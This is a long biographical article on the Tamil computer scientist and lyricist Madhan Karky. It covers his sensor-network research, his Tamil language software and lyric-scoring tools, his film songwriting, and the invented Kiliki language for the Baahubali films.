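# Madhan Karky: computer scientist, Tamil lyricist and builder of Tamil language tools

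## Computer science in Chennai and Brisbane, 1997 to 2013

Madhan Karky Vairamuthu, born in Chennai in 1980, is a computer scientist and one of the most prolific lyricists in the Tamil-language film industry of southern India. He holds a doctorate on networks of small battery-powered sensors, and he was teaching at an engineering college when his first film songs came out. He has since written more than a thousand songs by his own count, invented a language for the two *Baahubali* films and started a foundation that builds Tamil software. His two professions overlap unusually closely, as he has also published conference papers on software that analyses lyrics.

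Most published information about Karky's computer science career comes from Karky himself, through his website and interviews. At least one widely read online biography carries a warning that its writers may have taken undisclosed payment. Conference proceedings and library records provide an independent check, but they cover his research much better than his degrees.

### From Guindy to Queensland

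Karky told The Hindu in May 2011 that he had failed every subject except Tamil and English until he became interested in computers in high school. He got into Anna University in Chennai on his final marks and studied computer science at its College of Engineering, Guindy (CEG), from 1997 to 2001.

His final-year project was the Tamil Voice Engine, a text-to-speech program supervised by Professor T. V. Geetha. Tamil spelling is fairly regular, but a single letter can stand for a *k* or a *g* depending on its neighbours, so such a program cannot simply play one recording per letter. The Tamil Internet Conference, a yearly meeting on Tamil software, accepted a paper on the project for its session in Kuala Lumpur. In *The Multifaceted Lyricist Who Penned 'Selfie Pulla'*, Suresh dates Karky's interest in Tamil computing to this final year.

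As a student, Karky also wrote a spell checker for a Tamil word processor and a program that generated random but pronounceable names. The spell checker relied on a dictionary of roots. Tamil builds words by adding endings to a root, so a list of every finished form would be enormous. A checker that can strip the endings needs only the roots and the rules for endings.

Karky began a master's degree at the University of Queensland in Brisbane in 2003 and finished it in 2004. For one project, under the mathematician George Havas, he analysed an algorithm for putting a matrix of whole numbers into Hermite normal form, a standard triangular layout. For example, if a matrix has rows (2, 3) and (4, 5), subtracting twice the first row from the second gives (0, −1), and flipping the sign gives (0, 1). Subtracting three times that row from the first then gives (2, 0). With large matrices, the numbers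 in the intermediate steps can grow huge, so the choice of algorithm matters.

Karky's website describes this degree in two slightly different ways. On the front page, *Dr. Madhan Karky Vairamuthu*, he calls it an "M.Sc. by Research" with the top grade of 7 out of 7. The profile *Dr. Madhan Karky* (2026) lists it as an M.Sc. in Information Technology. His other projects at the time included a website for trading paintings and a voice-chat program, which look more like work for a coursework degree than a research degree.

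Karky did his doctorate at the same university from 2004 to 2007, under Maria Orlowska and Shazia Sadiq. He has said on his website and to The Hindu that he held a full scholarship. He also tutored undergraduates in relational databases and programming languages. According to Suresh, he took three levels of Mandarin to talk with Chinese students in his research group.

The thesis title, "Design considerations for query dissemination in wireless sensor networks", comes from a list of awarded degrees that the university's School of Information Technology and Electrical Engineering published. The papers from those years independently support it. Karky, Orlowska, Sadiq and fellow researcher Sudarsanan Nesamony published together from 2005 onwards. The Czech Academy of Sciences' library record for a paper by Nesamony, Vairamuthu and colleagues (2006) gives the second author's full name as Madhan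 Karky Vairamuthu.

### Asking a question of a sensor network

A wireless sensor network is a set of small devices, called nodes, that measure conditions around them and pass readings to one another by radio. Farmers can use one to monitor soil, and engineers can use one to monitor pipes. A query is a request for data from the network, much like a database query, except that the data are spread across many devices in the field. For example, someone at a base station might ask which nodes are reading above 40 degrees. Because each radio reaches only a short distance, the nodes relay the query outward, a process called query dissemination, and then relay the answers back.

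Each hop uses energy. A node runs on a small battery that nobody may ever replace, and it uses most of its charge on radio communication, far more than on measuring. Spreading questions wastefully therefore shortens the life of the whole network.

To count the difference, suppose a base station stands at the centre of a field, with four lines of five nodes running out from it. Each node can communicate only with its neighbours in the line, and only the fourth and fifth nodes on the third line are hot.

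The simplest method is flooding, in which every node that receives the query repeats it once. The base station and the 20 nodes each transmit once, for 21 messages. If the network already has the heat's location, only the base station and the first four nodes on the third line transmit the query, for 5 messages. With either method, the replies take five hops from the fifth node and four from the fourth, or nine messages if they travel separately. The full exchange takes 30 messages with flooding and 14 with a directed query. At one query a minute, the outward messages alone total 30,240 a day with flooding and 7,200 with directed queries.

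The directed method depends on the network having current information about which nodes are relevant, and keeping that information current takes messages too. In this example the directed method saves 16 messages per query, so flooding uses fewer messages overall if temperatures change so quickly that the updates take more than 16 messages between queries. A fixed property, such as a node's sensor type, only has to be recorded once. *An Adaptive Directed Query Dissemination Scheme for Wireless Sensor Networks*, by Chatterjea, De Luigi and Havinga, describes a method that directs queries by both sensor type and changing sensor values, using only information that each node has locally and without needing to know where the nodes are.

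The Queensland group worked on practical versions of such problems. Two 2005 papers with Karky as first author dealt with networks for telemetry, the collection of measurements at a distance. One covered general design and the other the allocation of radio channels. *On Sensor Network Segmentation for Urban Water Distribution Monitoring*, by Nesamony and colleagues, dealt with leaks in city water pipes, a pressing problem where water is scarce. It proposed using sensors to monitor the flow and dividing the pipe network into a hierarchy of segments, so that a search for a failed pipe could narrow from a large section to a smaller one. Computers cannot find the best division of a large network in reasonable time, so the paper offered a heuristic, a procedure that gives a workable answer but not necessarily the best one.

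During his doctorate, Karky wrote SENSE, the Simulated Environment of Networked Sensor Experiments, in Java to test heuristics. A simulator lets a researcher compare two methods on the same simulated network without buying hundreds of devices and waiting for their batteries to run out. The name can cause confusion because *Sense*, by Chen, Branch and colleagues, describes a different sensor-network simulator from Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in New York State.

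By 2007 the group was writing directly about queries. "Investigative Queries in Sensor Networks", with Karky again as first author, appeared that year in the workshop volume *Advances in Web and Network Technologies, and Information Management*, edited by Chang, Wang and colleagues. Two other 2007 papers dealt with mobile sinks, which move through a network to collect its data. Karky's thesis and its related papers concern data and radio networks, and the mobile sinks are about as close as they come to robots, the subject of *Enthiran*, the 2010 film that gave him his break.

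### The Tamil Computing Lab

Karky returned to CEG in December 2007 as a senior research fellow and spent about six months running research and student projects. He was a project scientist there from July 2008 to July 2009 and became an assistant professor in August 2009. His website lists only the assistant professorship, which makes it look as if he returned in 2009.

He taught advanced databases, principles of programming languages, environmental science and ethics for engineers, and a course on Tamil computing for doctoral students. He also coordinated the Tamil Computing Lab, where staff and students built software for the language. Karky told The Hindu that they set themselves challenges there with "no commerce involved". One project was meant to turn a written story into an animated film, with characters lip-synced to the dialogue. Papers from 2010 under the name FaceWaves describe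 parts of such a system, including speech matched to a two-dimensional face.

Karky was an author of nine papers in the Tamil Internet Conference's *Conference Papers* (2011). Geetha, his former project supervisor, and Ranjani Parthasarathi, also of Anna University, co-wrote seven of them. The nine include one on a search engine for the *Thirukkural* (a classical collection of Tamil couplets), one on an online dictionary, one on emotion in Tamil text and two on song lyrics.

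One of the nine describes a program that summarizes tourism documents in both Tamil and English. The program first converts each sentence into a graph of concepts. "John was playing in the garden" becomes the concept *play*, linked to John as the one who acts and to the garden as the place. The graph doesn't depend on the language, so the program can use the same seven templates, for subjects such as food, transport and distance, to pick out the facts for a summary in either one. The team reported 90 percent efficiency in a manual test, and noted that the figure also depends on the accuracy of the conversion and on how many words the dictionary covers.

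The lab's best-known program wrote cricket reports. Speaking to The Hindu, Karky called it "Auto Journalist" and said a user only had to feed in a scorecard. A month later, J. Jai Hari Raju, P. Indhu Reka, K. K. Nandavi and Karky presented what appears to be the same program in *Tamil Summary Generation for a Cricket Match*, another Tamil Internet Conference paper.

A user gives the program the ESPNcricinfo web address of a match. The program turns the scorecard into a row of numerical features in a database and searches past matches for patterns. It keeps the patterns that are frequent and reliable enough, which lets it add a similar event from an earlier game. It then picks sentence templates for the main events, varying the vocabulary and detail to suit how much the reader knows about cricket.

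Tamil nouns change their endings according to their role in the sentence. The name Raman, for example, becomes *Ramanai* when it is the object of a verb. The program therefore uses a morphological generator, software that adds these endings to a root, to produce the right form of each name. Finally, it chooses a layout based on how interesting it rates the match.

The team ran the program on 90 one-day internationals between nine countries and compared each report with two written by people, one of expert standard and one of average standard. They scored the program's reports for "humanness", using a weighted average of three measures: how far the two reports mention the same names and events, how many the program mentions relative to the human writer, and how closely the order matches. Most scores fell between 70 and 85 percent.

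Two reports can score in that range while sharing only half their content. Suppose a human report mentions ten names and events, the program's report mentions eight, and six appear in both. Between them the reports contain twelve different items, so the first measure is 6/12, or 50 percent. The second is 8/10, or 80 percent. If the order matches at 90 percent and the three measures count equally, the score is about 73 percent. This is a reasonable test of whether the program picked the events a cricket writer would pick, but it doesn't measure how well the Tamil reads. The paper itself lists machine learning as a way to make the reports "more human and interesting".

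The same team then presented a second paper on the cricket program, *On Interestingness Modeling and Humanness Evaluation*, in December 2011. Years later, in *Interestingness Calculation for Cricket Summary Generation*, Thendral, Subhashini and Karky calculated interest scores from the match histories of the two cricket teams.

Karky correctly states on his website that he has more than 40 publications. A list covering 2005 to 2018 has 40 titles, and his paper with Thendral and Subhashini brings the total to at least 41. Six of the 40 are about sensor networks and the rest are about language. All 40 have co-authors, and 23 appeared at the Tamil Internet Conference, so this is mostly the work of a team within one specialist community. Twenty-two date from 2009 to 2011, when Karky was at CEG and his film work was already taking off.

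Karky kept both jobs for a little over three years. In January 2013 he resigned from Anna University to work full time in films and on Tamil language research, and he set up the Karky Research Foundation for that research the same year.

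## Writing songs and dialogue, from Enthiran to a thousand songs

Karky started working in films while employed at CEG. His father, Vairamuthu, is a celebrated Tamil lyricist, but Karky told The Hindu in 2011 that he had approached film-makers for about two years without mentioning him. He then messaged Shankar, the director of *Enthiran*, a science-fiction film about a robot that falls in love. Karky suggested that his technical background and his love of lyrics might both be useful. Shankar met him, liked the lyrics he had brought and only later learned who his father was.

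This is Karky's own account, and its dates are a little hard to reconcile. Online biographies say he approached Shankar in 2008, but he returned from Brisbane only in December 2007. He may have started looking for film work while still in Australia, or "about two years" may be a loose figure.

### Three first songs

People name different songs as Karky's debut because he wrote, recorded and released his first songs in different orders. NDTV names "Irumbile Oru Idhayam" ("a heart in iron"), from the 2010 film *Enthiran*. According to *Frequently Asked Questions*, a page on Karky's website, that was the first film song he wrote. The first released was "Odo Odo", also listed as "Ododi Poren", from the 2009 film *Kanden Kadhalai*.

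Karky says the first song he recorded was "Hola Amigo", for *Ilamai Idho Idho*. Filmographies credit him with four other songs in that film, but list a "Hola Amigo" under *Rum*, from 2017. The song may have moved from one film to the other.

### Dialogue for a robot

Shankar also brought Karky in to work on the dialogue of *Enthiran*. Karky has said that almost every scene had three drafts, one each by Shankar, Karky and Sujatha, a novelist who had often worked with the director. Shankar read all three and used whatever fitted best. Sujatha died early in the film's preparation, so he and Karky shared a credit without working together.

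Karky says his first line of dialogue was the single word "Dot". At least one online biography credits him alone with the climax of *Enthiran*, but Karky says only that he co-wrote the film. NDTV called him an expert in robotics and reported that he was especially useful for robotic terminology. His research wasn't in robotics, but as a computer scientist he could still tell Shankar how an engineer would talk about a machine. He later co-wrote the dialogue of *Nanban*, Shankar's 2012 remake of the Hindi film *3 Idiots*.

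### From the director's brief to the finished line

A Tamil film song usually starts with a situation in the story and a tune, and the lyricist writes words to fit both. In Film Companion's *Madhan Karky*, an interview from about 2018, Karky said the hardest briefs were those with almost no information. Dozens of times the whole request was "love duet", and he didn't know which character would sing, where the song would come in the film or whether it was happy or sad.

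He therefore made a questionnaire for directors. He modelled it on a software requirements specification, in which a client and a programmer agree what a program has to do before anyone writes it. Karky asks whether the language should be folk, contemporary or classical, and who the song is for. He also needs to know who will sing it. Tamil has some sounds that are difficult for people who speak other languages, such as the *zh* in *Tamizh* itself, and he saw no point in writing them for Javed Ali, who is best known for singing in Hindi.

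If the answers still give him little to work with, Karky looks for a theme with its own vocabulary. "Kadhal Cassata" compares love to different desserts. In "Ennamo Edho", from the 2011 film *Ko*, the hero is a photographer, so Karky described his confusion in love as *kuviyamillaa*, "out of focus". The heroine in *Naan Ee* makes miniature sculptures, and he wrote a line for her that puns on *pencilai* (the English word "pencil" with a Tamil object ending) and *pen silai* ("statue of a woman").

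Composers then usually give Karky a melody with placeholder syllables, which he replaces with words. His blog post *Lyric Engineering* (2009) gives a typical pattern, written in English letters as *thananana thananana thananana thaanaa*. In Tamil metre a short vowel counts as one unit of time and a long vowel as two. *Tha-na-na-na* has four short vowels and *thaa-naa* has two long ones, so each lasts four units. The line therefore has four equal groups, and the lyricist needs words that divide the same way.

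Karky does some of this search with Emoni, a rhyme finder he wrote in Java. It takes a Tamil word and returns others that rhyme with it. He told Film Companion that he once got stuck looking for a robotic term to fit a tune by the composer A. R. Rahman, and the program gave him *thaemanam*, "wear and tear". Emoni could match only the sound, so Karky had to recognize that a word for the wearing down of machine parts would work in a song about a robot.

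A rhyme finder doesn't help when a lyricist has a word with the right meaning but the wrong sound. *Inside Madhan Karky's quirky experiments with Tamil* (Sharma, 2018) describes such a case in a song for the 2011 film *180*. Karky had written a line about raining thoughts like a cloud, using *megam*, the common word for cloud. The composer wanted a short vowel where *megam* has a long *e*, so Karky looked up synonyms in a dictionary and found *kondal*.

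The replacement works because the two words have the same pattern in traditional Tamil metre. The first syllable of *megam* has a long vowel, while the first syllable of *kondal* has a short vowel followed by a closing *n*. Tamil prosody treats each syllable as a single unit, so the rest of the line did not need to change.

Karky told Sharma that he had used Chol, his foundation's dictionary. *180* came out two years before he started the foundation, so he probably used an earlier version or the online dictionary from his lab at CEG.

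### Lyrics as an optimization problem

Karky calls this way of working "lyric engineering", a term he introduced in the 2009 blog post, almost a year before *Enthiran* came out. The lyricist Na. Muthukumar had congratulated him on his first songs and asked how many collections of poetry he had published. Karky had published none and didn't consider himself a poet, so he sat down in a café to work out what he did instead.

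He answered that he solved an optimization problem, which means finding the best result that satisfies a set of conditions. The words have to match the tune exactly, form meaningful sentences that suit the situation, and have sounds that suit the mood. Within those limits, the lyricist should rhyme as much as possible and choose words that are simple, new to songs and related in meaning.

This definition includes three traditional kinds of rhyme. Words rhyme in *monai* if they share their first letter, in *edhugai* if they share their second, and in *iyaibu* if they share their last. A Tamil letter often stands for a consonant and vowel together, such as *pa* or *ru*. *Paravai* ("bird") and *pachai* ("green") rhyme in monai because both begin with *pa*, and *aruvi* ("waterfall") and *viruppu* ("liking") rhyme in edhugai because *ru* is the second letter of each.

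A computer can easily check metre and rhyme. By 2009 Karky had small programs that grouped words by length and rhyme and turned a tune into a template. The other conditions are much harder to put into numbers, and some of them conflict. For example, a word that no songwriter has used before may be one that listeners don't know. Karky also gave no formula for weighing rhyme against meaning or freshness. At this stage, lyric engineering helped Karky organize his work, but he still had to choose the best line.

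### Measuring how pleasant a word sounds

Rahman once asked Karky for a list of pleasant-sounding words. Karky told Film Companion that the request made him wonder how anyone could measure how pleasant a word sounds. To him, *sakkarai*, which means sugar, sounds bitter, while *nilavembu*, the name of a bitter plant, sounds sweet.

His group scored the pleasantness of Tamil words by how a speaker produces their sounds. Beulah, Karky and colleagues (2011) presented a first paper, *Pleasantness Scoring Models for Tamil Lyrics*, at an artificial intelligence conference in India. Two more papers, in the 2013 Tamil Internet Conference proceedings (INFITT, *TI 2013*, 2013), describe what goes into the score. Long vowels and nasal sounds such as *m* and *n* raise it. The score also depends on the type of each consonant and where in the mouth the speaker blocks or narrows the flow of air. It doesn't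 take into account the word's meaning or the music.

This fits Karky's two examples. *Nilavembu* has an *n*, an *m* and a long *e*, while *sakkarai* has no nasals and a hard double *k* in the middle. The highest-scoring word was *aala*, the name of a bird, which Karky used in a song for the 2018 film *Lakshmi*.

The researchers scored 1,200 Tamil lyrics for pleasantness, rhyme and freshness, and compared the scores with people's judgements. For freshness, they tracked how song vocabulary changed from one decade to the next and gave higher scores to songs with words that had not appeared before. This offers a way to measure a problem Karky had described to The Hindu in 2011, when he complained that lyricists "lock ourselves in the same set of words", such as those for sky, cloud, love and wind.

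One of the 2013 papers describes how to turn ten features of a lyric, including its length, mood, rhyme and pleasantness, into a drawing of a flower. The drawings were meant to help people browsing a lyrics website find similar songs by looking for similar flowers.

Karky told Sharma that many of the songs in which he used these techniques had been huge hits. That isn't good evidence that the scores work, because the songs also had famous composers, singers and film stars. A better test would compare high-scoring and low-scoring songs by the same composer. He also claims that the tools save him a lot of time, which is easier to believe because a program can go through a dictionary much faster than a person.

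### The simile generator

Tamil songs have long compared women's faces to the moon. Karky wanted to know why, and whether a program could learn to make its own comparisons. He told Film Companion that his team gave a program thousands of lyrics from the 1950s onwards and more than 70,000 nouns. The program used graph theory, the mathematics of points and the links between them.

In such a graph, each noun can be a point, with links to its properties and to the nouns that songwriters have compared it with. The program looks for two nouns that share a property but aren't linked to each other. For example, hair and railway lines are both long. If no lyric in the collection compares them, the program can produce "tresses as long as the rails", one of the similes it generated.

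With 70,000 nouns, there are about 4.9 billion possible pairs, counting "hair like rails" and "rails like hair" separately. Karky told Sharma that the program could generate thousands of similes in a second. Finding the few that a songwriter would want is the difficult part.

In the program's best-known output, a relationship that gives happiness is like a festival. Karky told The Hindu in 2013 that it was the program's first simile. He posted it on Twitter and asked people to guess the lyricist, and some thought it sounded like his father or Vaali, another famous Tamil songwriter. This was an informal Turing test, in which people try to tell a machine's writing from a person's, but it used only one simile, which Karky had picked. He still gave the same example in both of the 2018 interviews.

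The program also produced "a wife that hits like the waves". The two nouns share a verb, since waves hit the shore and a person can hit someone, but the program had no information about what the line would suggest about a marriage. A collection of Tamil similes by Nithiyananthan, Raveendra and Thayasivam (2025), in *TSD*, includes "your memory strikes like waves", which would suit a love song. People read the two lines differently because of what they know about memories and wives.

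*Simile Generation* (2014), by Elanchezhiyan, Tamil Selvi and colleagues, with Karky as the last author, describes what seems to be an earlier version without the graph. The researchers analysed 2,500 lyrics and 1,330 explanations of couplets from the *Thirukkural*, and found about 900 sentence patterns for similes. One pattern is noun, "like", verb, noun, as in "tortoise-like crawling child". To fill these patterns, the program randomly picked two different things that shared at least one attribute, such as a colour, shape, size or action.

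A web crawler collected the attributes from sites such as Wikipedia, but it also collected a lot of irrelevant material. Encyclopedias also leave out the imaginary things that happen in songs. In one Tamil lyric, for example, the singer asks the moon to bring flowers. The team took such attributes from lyrics and entered them by hand.

The paper lists ten sample outputs, including "a woman proud as a peacock", "love as stubborn as a child" and "a body soft as a flower". Comparing love to a stubborn child is pleasantly surprising, but comparing a soft body to a flower is the sort of comparison the program was meant to avoid. The researchers called the project a work in progress and didn't report how many outputs were usable.

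They didn't release their data either, as Nithiyananthan and colleagues point out. The 2025 team published 1,520 Tamil similes and tested four language models on 100 of them. They hid the word for the thing in the comparison, such as "waves", and asked each model for its ten best guesses. The best model's guesses included the original word 38 percent of the time. These were small models that fill in missing words, so the result is weak evidence of how well current chatbots would do. The test also isn't a fair measure of originality, because a new and better comparison would get no credit.

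### Could a program write the whole song?

From the start, Karky wanted to automate the whole process. In the 2009 post he described himself and his software together as a system named "karky", which he dreamed of making fully automatic by "slowly removing myself from it". The next year he and a colleague, S. Dharmalingam, presented LaaLaLaa, a framework for generating lyrics to fit a given tune and subject.

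By 2013 his stated aim was more modest. He told The Hindu that he was close to completing a program to help lyricists write songs from stories and tunes, and that he didn't want to replace them. Users would choose a song's type, mood and style. Karky's group had just sorted Tamil lyrics the same way, using ten themes, six moods and four styles, which gives 240 combinations.

In the 2018 interviews, Karky described a more personal aim. He told Sharma that he was trying to "model me", and told Film Companion he hoped that after his death the system would still write as he does. He said people were happy for machines to do mechanical work and should be just as open to them in the arts. He expected that "when machines start writing, humankind will start thinking very differently".

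Karky thought the program mainly lacked knowledge. He said lyricists draw on everything they know as well as their emotions, though people usually cite a computer's lack of emotions as the reason it can't write songs. His program could already produce rhymes and similes, so his team was building a database of countries, rivers, mountains and other places to give it more to write about. The example of the wife and the waves is good evidence for his view, because the program failed there for lack of information about people.

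These interviews took place more than four years before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Programs trained on huge amounts of text can now write complete lyrics, and Tamil film-makers have started to use them. According to 123telugu's *Anirudh's honest confession of using ChatGPT to make music wins hearts* (2025), the composer Anirudh Ravichander, who has worked with Karky, used ChatGPT when he got stuck on a couple of lines.

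Karky doesn't seem to have given an English-language interview about such programs, so it isn't clear whether he still holds his 2018 view. In 2026 his website listed "lyricist modeling", rhyme analysis and scoring among the topics of lyric engineering, but didn't mention a finished program that writes songs.

### Hits, awards and a thousand songs

Karky won Best Find of the Year for *Enthiran* at the Vijay Awards, which a Tamil television channel runs. He later won the Filmfare Award for best Tamil lyricist for "Pookkalae Sattru Oyivedungal", from the 2015 film *I*, and a South Indian International Movie Award for "Munnal Kadhali", from *Miruthan*.

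In a profile on his website, Karky (2026) says that "Ennamo Edho" was number one on most charts for over six months. He doesn't say which charts, but The Hindu reported in May 2011 that the song had been climbing steadily. He also says that "Asku Laska", from *Nanban*, which uses words from 16 languages, including different ways to say "I love you", topped radio charts in Singapore for more than a year. Karky told The Hindu that he wanted audiences to learn something from the song instead of "catchy mumbo-jumbo".

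His lyrics often use wordplay and other languages. He wrote a song in Portuguese for *180* and one in Mandarin, which he had studied in Brisbane, for *7aum Arivu*. In "Aila Aila", from *I*, each line has one meaning for the listener and another for someone watching the scene. "Megha Ragame" consists entirely of palindromes. Its title reads the same in both directions in Tamil script, where the letters are *me-ga-raa-ga-me*.

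Karky says he passed 1,000 songs in 2025 with "Smoking Kills", from the film *Parandhu Po*, and that the songs come from more than 400 films. Film Companion reported around 2018 that his methods let him write as many as 200 songs a year. According to his 2026 profile, his career has lasted 15 years, so 1,000 songs is an average of about 67 a year.

Two hundred songs a year is about three times Karky's usual output. At that rate he would have reached 1,000 songs in five years. He has averaged about two and a half songs per film, so he would have needed around 80 films a year, but his actual average is about 27. Even in 2014, one of his busiest years, a published filmography lists only a little over 60 songs. He may have written 200 in one exceptional year if the figure includes unreleased songs and songs outside film.

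## Inventing the Kiliki language for Baahubali

Karky wrote the Tamil lyrics and dialogue for both *Baahubali* films (2015 and 2017), the Telugu director S. S. Rajamouli's fantasy epic about an ancient kingdom. He also invented Kiliki, the language of the Kalakeya, a brutal tribe that attacks the kingdom in the first film. Kiliki began as a game with children in Australia and now has an alphabet, a dictionary and web pages.

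### Writing the films in Tamil

Karky had already worked with Rajamouli on *Naan Ee*, the Tamil version of Rajamouli's 2012 film *Eega*. Karky told NDTV that the director liked the Tamil songs better than the Telugu ones. One lyric about joining two hearts led Rajamouli to write a new scene in which the heroine gets the idea of carving a heart within a heart on a pencil.

Rajamouli then described a war fantasy set a thousand years ago and asked whether Karky could write dialogue in chaste Tamil, a formal style that avoids slang and borrowed words. Karky wrote a trial page and got the job.

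The crew made *Baahubali* in Telugu and Tamil at the same time, so Karky wrote a full Tamil script rather than a translation for dubbing. Each character had a 100-page description, which helped him give them different ways of speaking. He said many lines were completely different in the two versions. He also estimated that the writers drafted more than half the scenes in Tamil first, a surprisingly high share for a Telugu director with his own Telugu writers.

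### A game with children

Kiliki grew out of Click, an earlier invented language whose name Karky usually spells Cliq. During his doctorate he babysat Tamil children and taught them bits of the languages he knew. In The Hindu's *Karky and the kids*, he recalled that they kept finding complications, such as having to remember the gender of an object. So he and the children made up a language that would be as easy as the click of a mouse. The children read its name as "See, I like you".

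The game lasted a few weeks. Karky told The Hindu that they made a small book of 50 words, but he told HuffPost India that they reached 100. They also wrote a song, which he has since called "horrible". All of this comes from Karky, who has told much the same story since 2015.

Some reports mention an African language named Click, but no such language is known. Firstpost's *Baahubali does a Lord of the Rings!* (2015), for example, mentions an article Karky had read, which said that Click was the world's first language and no longer exists. Clicks are a type of consonant, and millions of people use them every day in living languages such as Xhosa and Zulu.

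### An enemy nobody can understand

Karky has given different accounts of who first suggested a new language for the film. In 2015 he told HuffPost India that he had proposed it to Rajamouli, citing examples such as Elvish from *The Lord of the Rings* and Klingon from *Star Trek*. In *KiLiKi*, Karky (2020) wrote that Rajamouli had asked him to find a foreign language or create one. Either way, Rajamouli didn't want such a violent tribe to speak a real language, because that might offend its speakers.

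Karky went back to his old file of Click words and spent about three months developing them with Rajamouli. The director decided not to subtitle the new language, and every version of the film kept the Kiliki lines. Karky told HuffPost India that they wanted to convey the terror of hearing an enemy speak an unknown language on the battlefield. The words therefore had to sound frightening to people who didn't understand them.

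Tamil words don't always sound like what they mean. Karky told The Hindu that someone who doesn't speak Tamil would tend to hear *sakkarai* (sugar) as harsh and *nilavembu* (a bitter plant) as sweet. In Kiliki, he could choose sounds to suit the meaning. *Groki*, with its hard *g* and *k*, means "kill", while *moova*, with a soft *m* and a long vowel, means "love". The word for "blood", *brrusla*, has a rolled *r* to make it sound aggressive. Some words imitate a sound, such as *isss*, which means "peace".

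The idea is reasonable, because in a well-known experiment most people match the invented word "kiki" to a spiky shape and "bouba" to a round one. But Karky doesn't seem to have tested his own words by playing them to strangers and asking which ones sounded violent.

Karky built up Kiliki's vocabulary by translating the Kalakeya dialogue from Tamil. When he needed a word that wasn't yet in his dictionary, he coined one that didn't sound like any of the others. He also added a grammar rule whenever a sentence needed one, and ended up with about 750 words and 40 rules.

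One rule forms opposites by reversing sounds. *Min* means "I" and *nim* means "you", a pair that Karky kept from Click. Bhat (2017) gives two more pairs in *Baahubali*, an article for the Indian magazine *Swarajya*: *moova* ("love") and *vamoo* ("hate"), and *fuhu* ("go") and *hufu* ("come"). These two swap whole syllables, while *min* and *nim* swap single sounds. A learner who knows one word can work out its opposite, but the pairs are easy to mix up, and confusing *min* with *nim* turns "I kill you" into "you kill me".

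Kiliki also uses clicks as grammatical markers. Karky told HuffPost India that the "tsk" people make to show disapproval marks a plural, and that a click that sounds like starting a hard *t* without finishing it marks possession. He later told NDTV that clicks also marked tense, but the sentences he gave HuffPost India use them only for plurals and possession.

Karky says Kiliki has no word for "sorry", and Bhat explains that such a bloodthirsty tribe would never apologize. Online biographies exaggerate this by claiming that the language has no words for remorse.

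### What cinema audiences heard

The public first heard Kiliki before the film came out. Prabhakar, who plays the Kalakeya leader, spoke a few lines at the soundtrack launch, as 123telugu's *Interesting facts behind the invention of Baahubali's 'Kiliki' language* (2015) reported that June. Karky had taught the actors through voice notes and was on set for most of the Kalakeya scenes. He calls Prabhakar the first student of the language.

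Onmanorama's *Nimta doosra selma* (2017) spells one line from the film as "Nim kle gadeetvoo tta corota-jra reyy... fuhoo kle". Karky translated it for HuffPost India as "Drop your weapons in the field and run away." *Nim* means "you", and the click *kle* makes it plural because the leader is talking to an army. *Fuhoo* appears to be Bhat's *fuhu*, "go", with the same plural click. Tamil also adds an ending to a command when it is given to several people. Karky translated the sentence only as a whole, so the words in the middle are harder to identify.

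According to Onmanorama, some people in the audience thought the sound system had broken down. But NDTV's *In Baahubali, the Invention of a New Language Called Kiliki* praised Kiliki for conveying pride, dread and panic without subtitles. In *There is only one speaker of this language*, posted on a translators' forum, Balasubramaniam L. found it "extremely plausible and convincing", but thought Prabhakar had invented it.

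He also pointed out that the film provides a translation. Viewers could see Prabhakar's face and the armies around him too, so it's difficult to say how much of the fear came from the words. A fairer test would be to play the lines without the pictures.

Viewers probably heard only part of the vocabulary. Karky told NDTV that the dialogue for the whole film ran to just under 30 pages, and most of that is ordinary Tamil or Telugu. If the Kalakeya had three pages of 200 words each, they would speak 600 words, fewer than the 750 in Karky's dictionary even if no word appeared twice.

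Firstpost guessed that Kiliki "must be" the first full language created for a film character in India, but didn't compare it with earlier films. Karky calls it "one of the most ambitious feats of language creation in Indian cinema" in his own 2026 profile. No academic linguist seems to have published an assessment of Kiliki. Bhat's article comes closest, but it relies heavily on Karky's explanations.

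The songs in both Baahubali films were in ordinary languages such as Tamil and Telugu, although Karky Research Foundation's *What is Kiliki?* states that they were entirely in Kiliki. Karky wrote one Kiliki song for the tribe with the composer M. M. Keeravani, but the film-makers left it out. After the first film, he wrote "Baaha Kiliki" with the singer Smita and the composer Achu. He says the song and a cover of it have passed 100 million views on YouTube.

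### An alphabet and a website

Kiliki had no script at the time of the first film, so Karky wrote it in English letters. He was reluctant to publish his word list and grammar. The producer Shobu Yarlagadda encouraged him to document the language properly, and Karky spent about two years on it before the public launch in 2020.

He designed letters and numerals from simple shapes such as circles, lines and stars, and tried them out on his son, who learned the numerals in two minutes. A friend, Udhayan, turned the characters into a computer font within a month. Rajamouli launched the site, kiliki.in, on 21 February 2020, International Mother Language Day. It had a 3,000-word dictionary, videos, word games and a tool for writing names in the new script.

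The Hindu reported that people could learn the Kiliki alphabet in an hour through 22 symbols. The Kiliki website's current front page, *Learn the world's newest language*, lists 39 letters: 22 consonants, 12 vowels and five clicks. A vowel can sit on top of a consonant to form a combined letter, somewhat as in Tamil.

Each letter has only one sound, so people have to spell a name as they say it. The kiLiki Blog's *How To Get Your Name Right in KiLiKi?* (2020) points out that typing "Rita" with a capital *R* produces a click followed by "ita". The script has no *ou*, so Rajamouli becomes *raajamavli*. The same post, published six days after the launch, claimed that more than 50,000 people had tried the name tool. That shows curiosity, but writing a name takes a few seconds and doesn't require learning any Kiliki.

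### How a Kiliki sentence works

The kiLiki Blog's lessons explain the grammar in enough detail to parse a sentence. *Parts of Face* (2020), for example, gives "min mumuni-ga min-ta maa-ya", which means "I kissed my mother".

| Kiliki | How it is built | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| min | no ending, because it is the subject | I |
| mumuni-ga | *mumu* ("lip") + *-ni* for a verb + *-ga* for the past | kissed |
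| min-ta | *min* ("I") + *-ta* for possession | my |
| maa-ya | *maa* ("mother") + *-ya* for the object of the verb | mother |

Changing *-ga* to *-de* makes the verb present, and changing it to *-fu* makes it future. These endings mark tense, a role NDTV had reported for clicks. A click still marks the plural, but possession now uses *-ta*, which may come from the old click *tta*. The lessons therefore describe a revised version of the language the actors spoke.

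Because *-ya* marks the object, the words can go in any order. The kiLiki Blog's *Noun and Cases* (2020) gives "min laakeeni nim-ya" for "I like you" and lists all six orders of the three words, which all mean the same thing. The language has nine cases, including one for addressing someone or something, as in *yeeti-hoa*, "oh tree!"

The published grammar of Kiliki is much more like Tamil than Mandarin, because it uses noun endings where Mandarin generally uses separate words. Bhat noticed that the case endings came from Tamil, but still thought Kiliki's sentence structure was closer to Mandarin. Bhat also noticed that the number system resembled Mandarin's.

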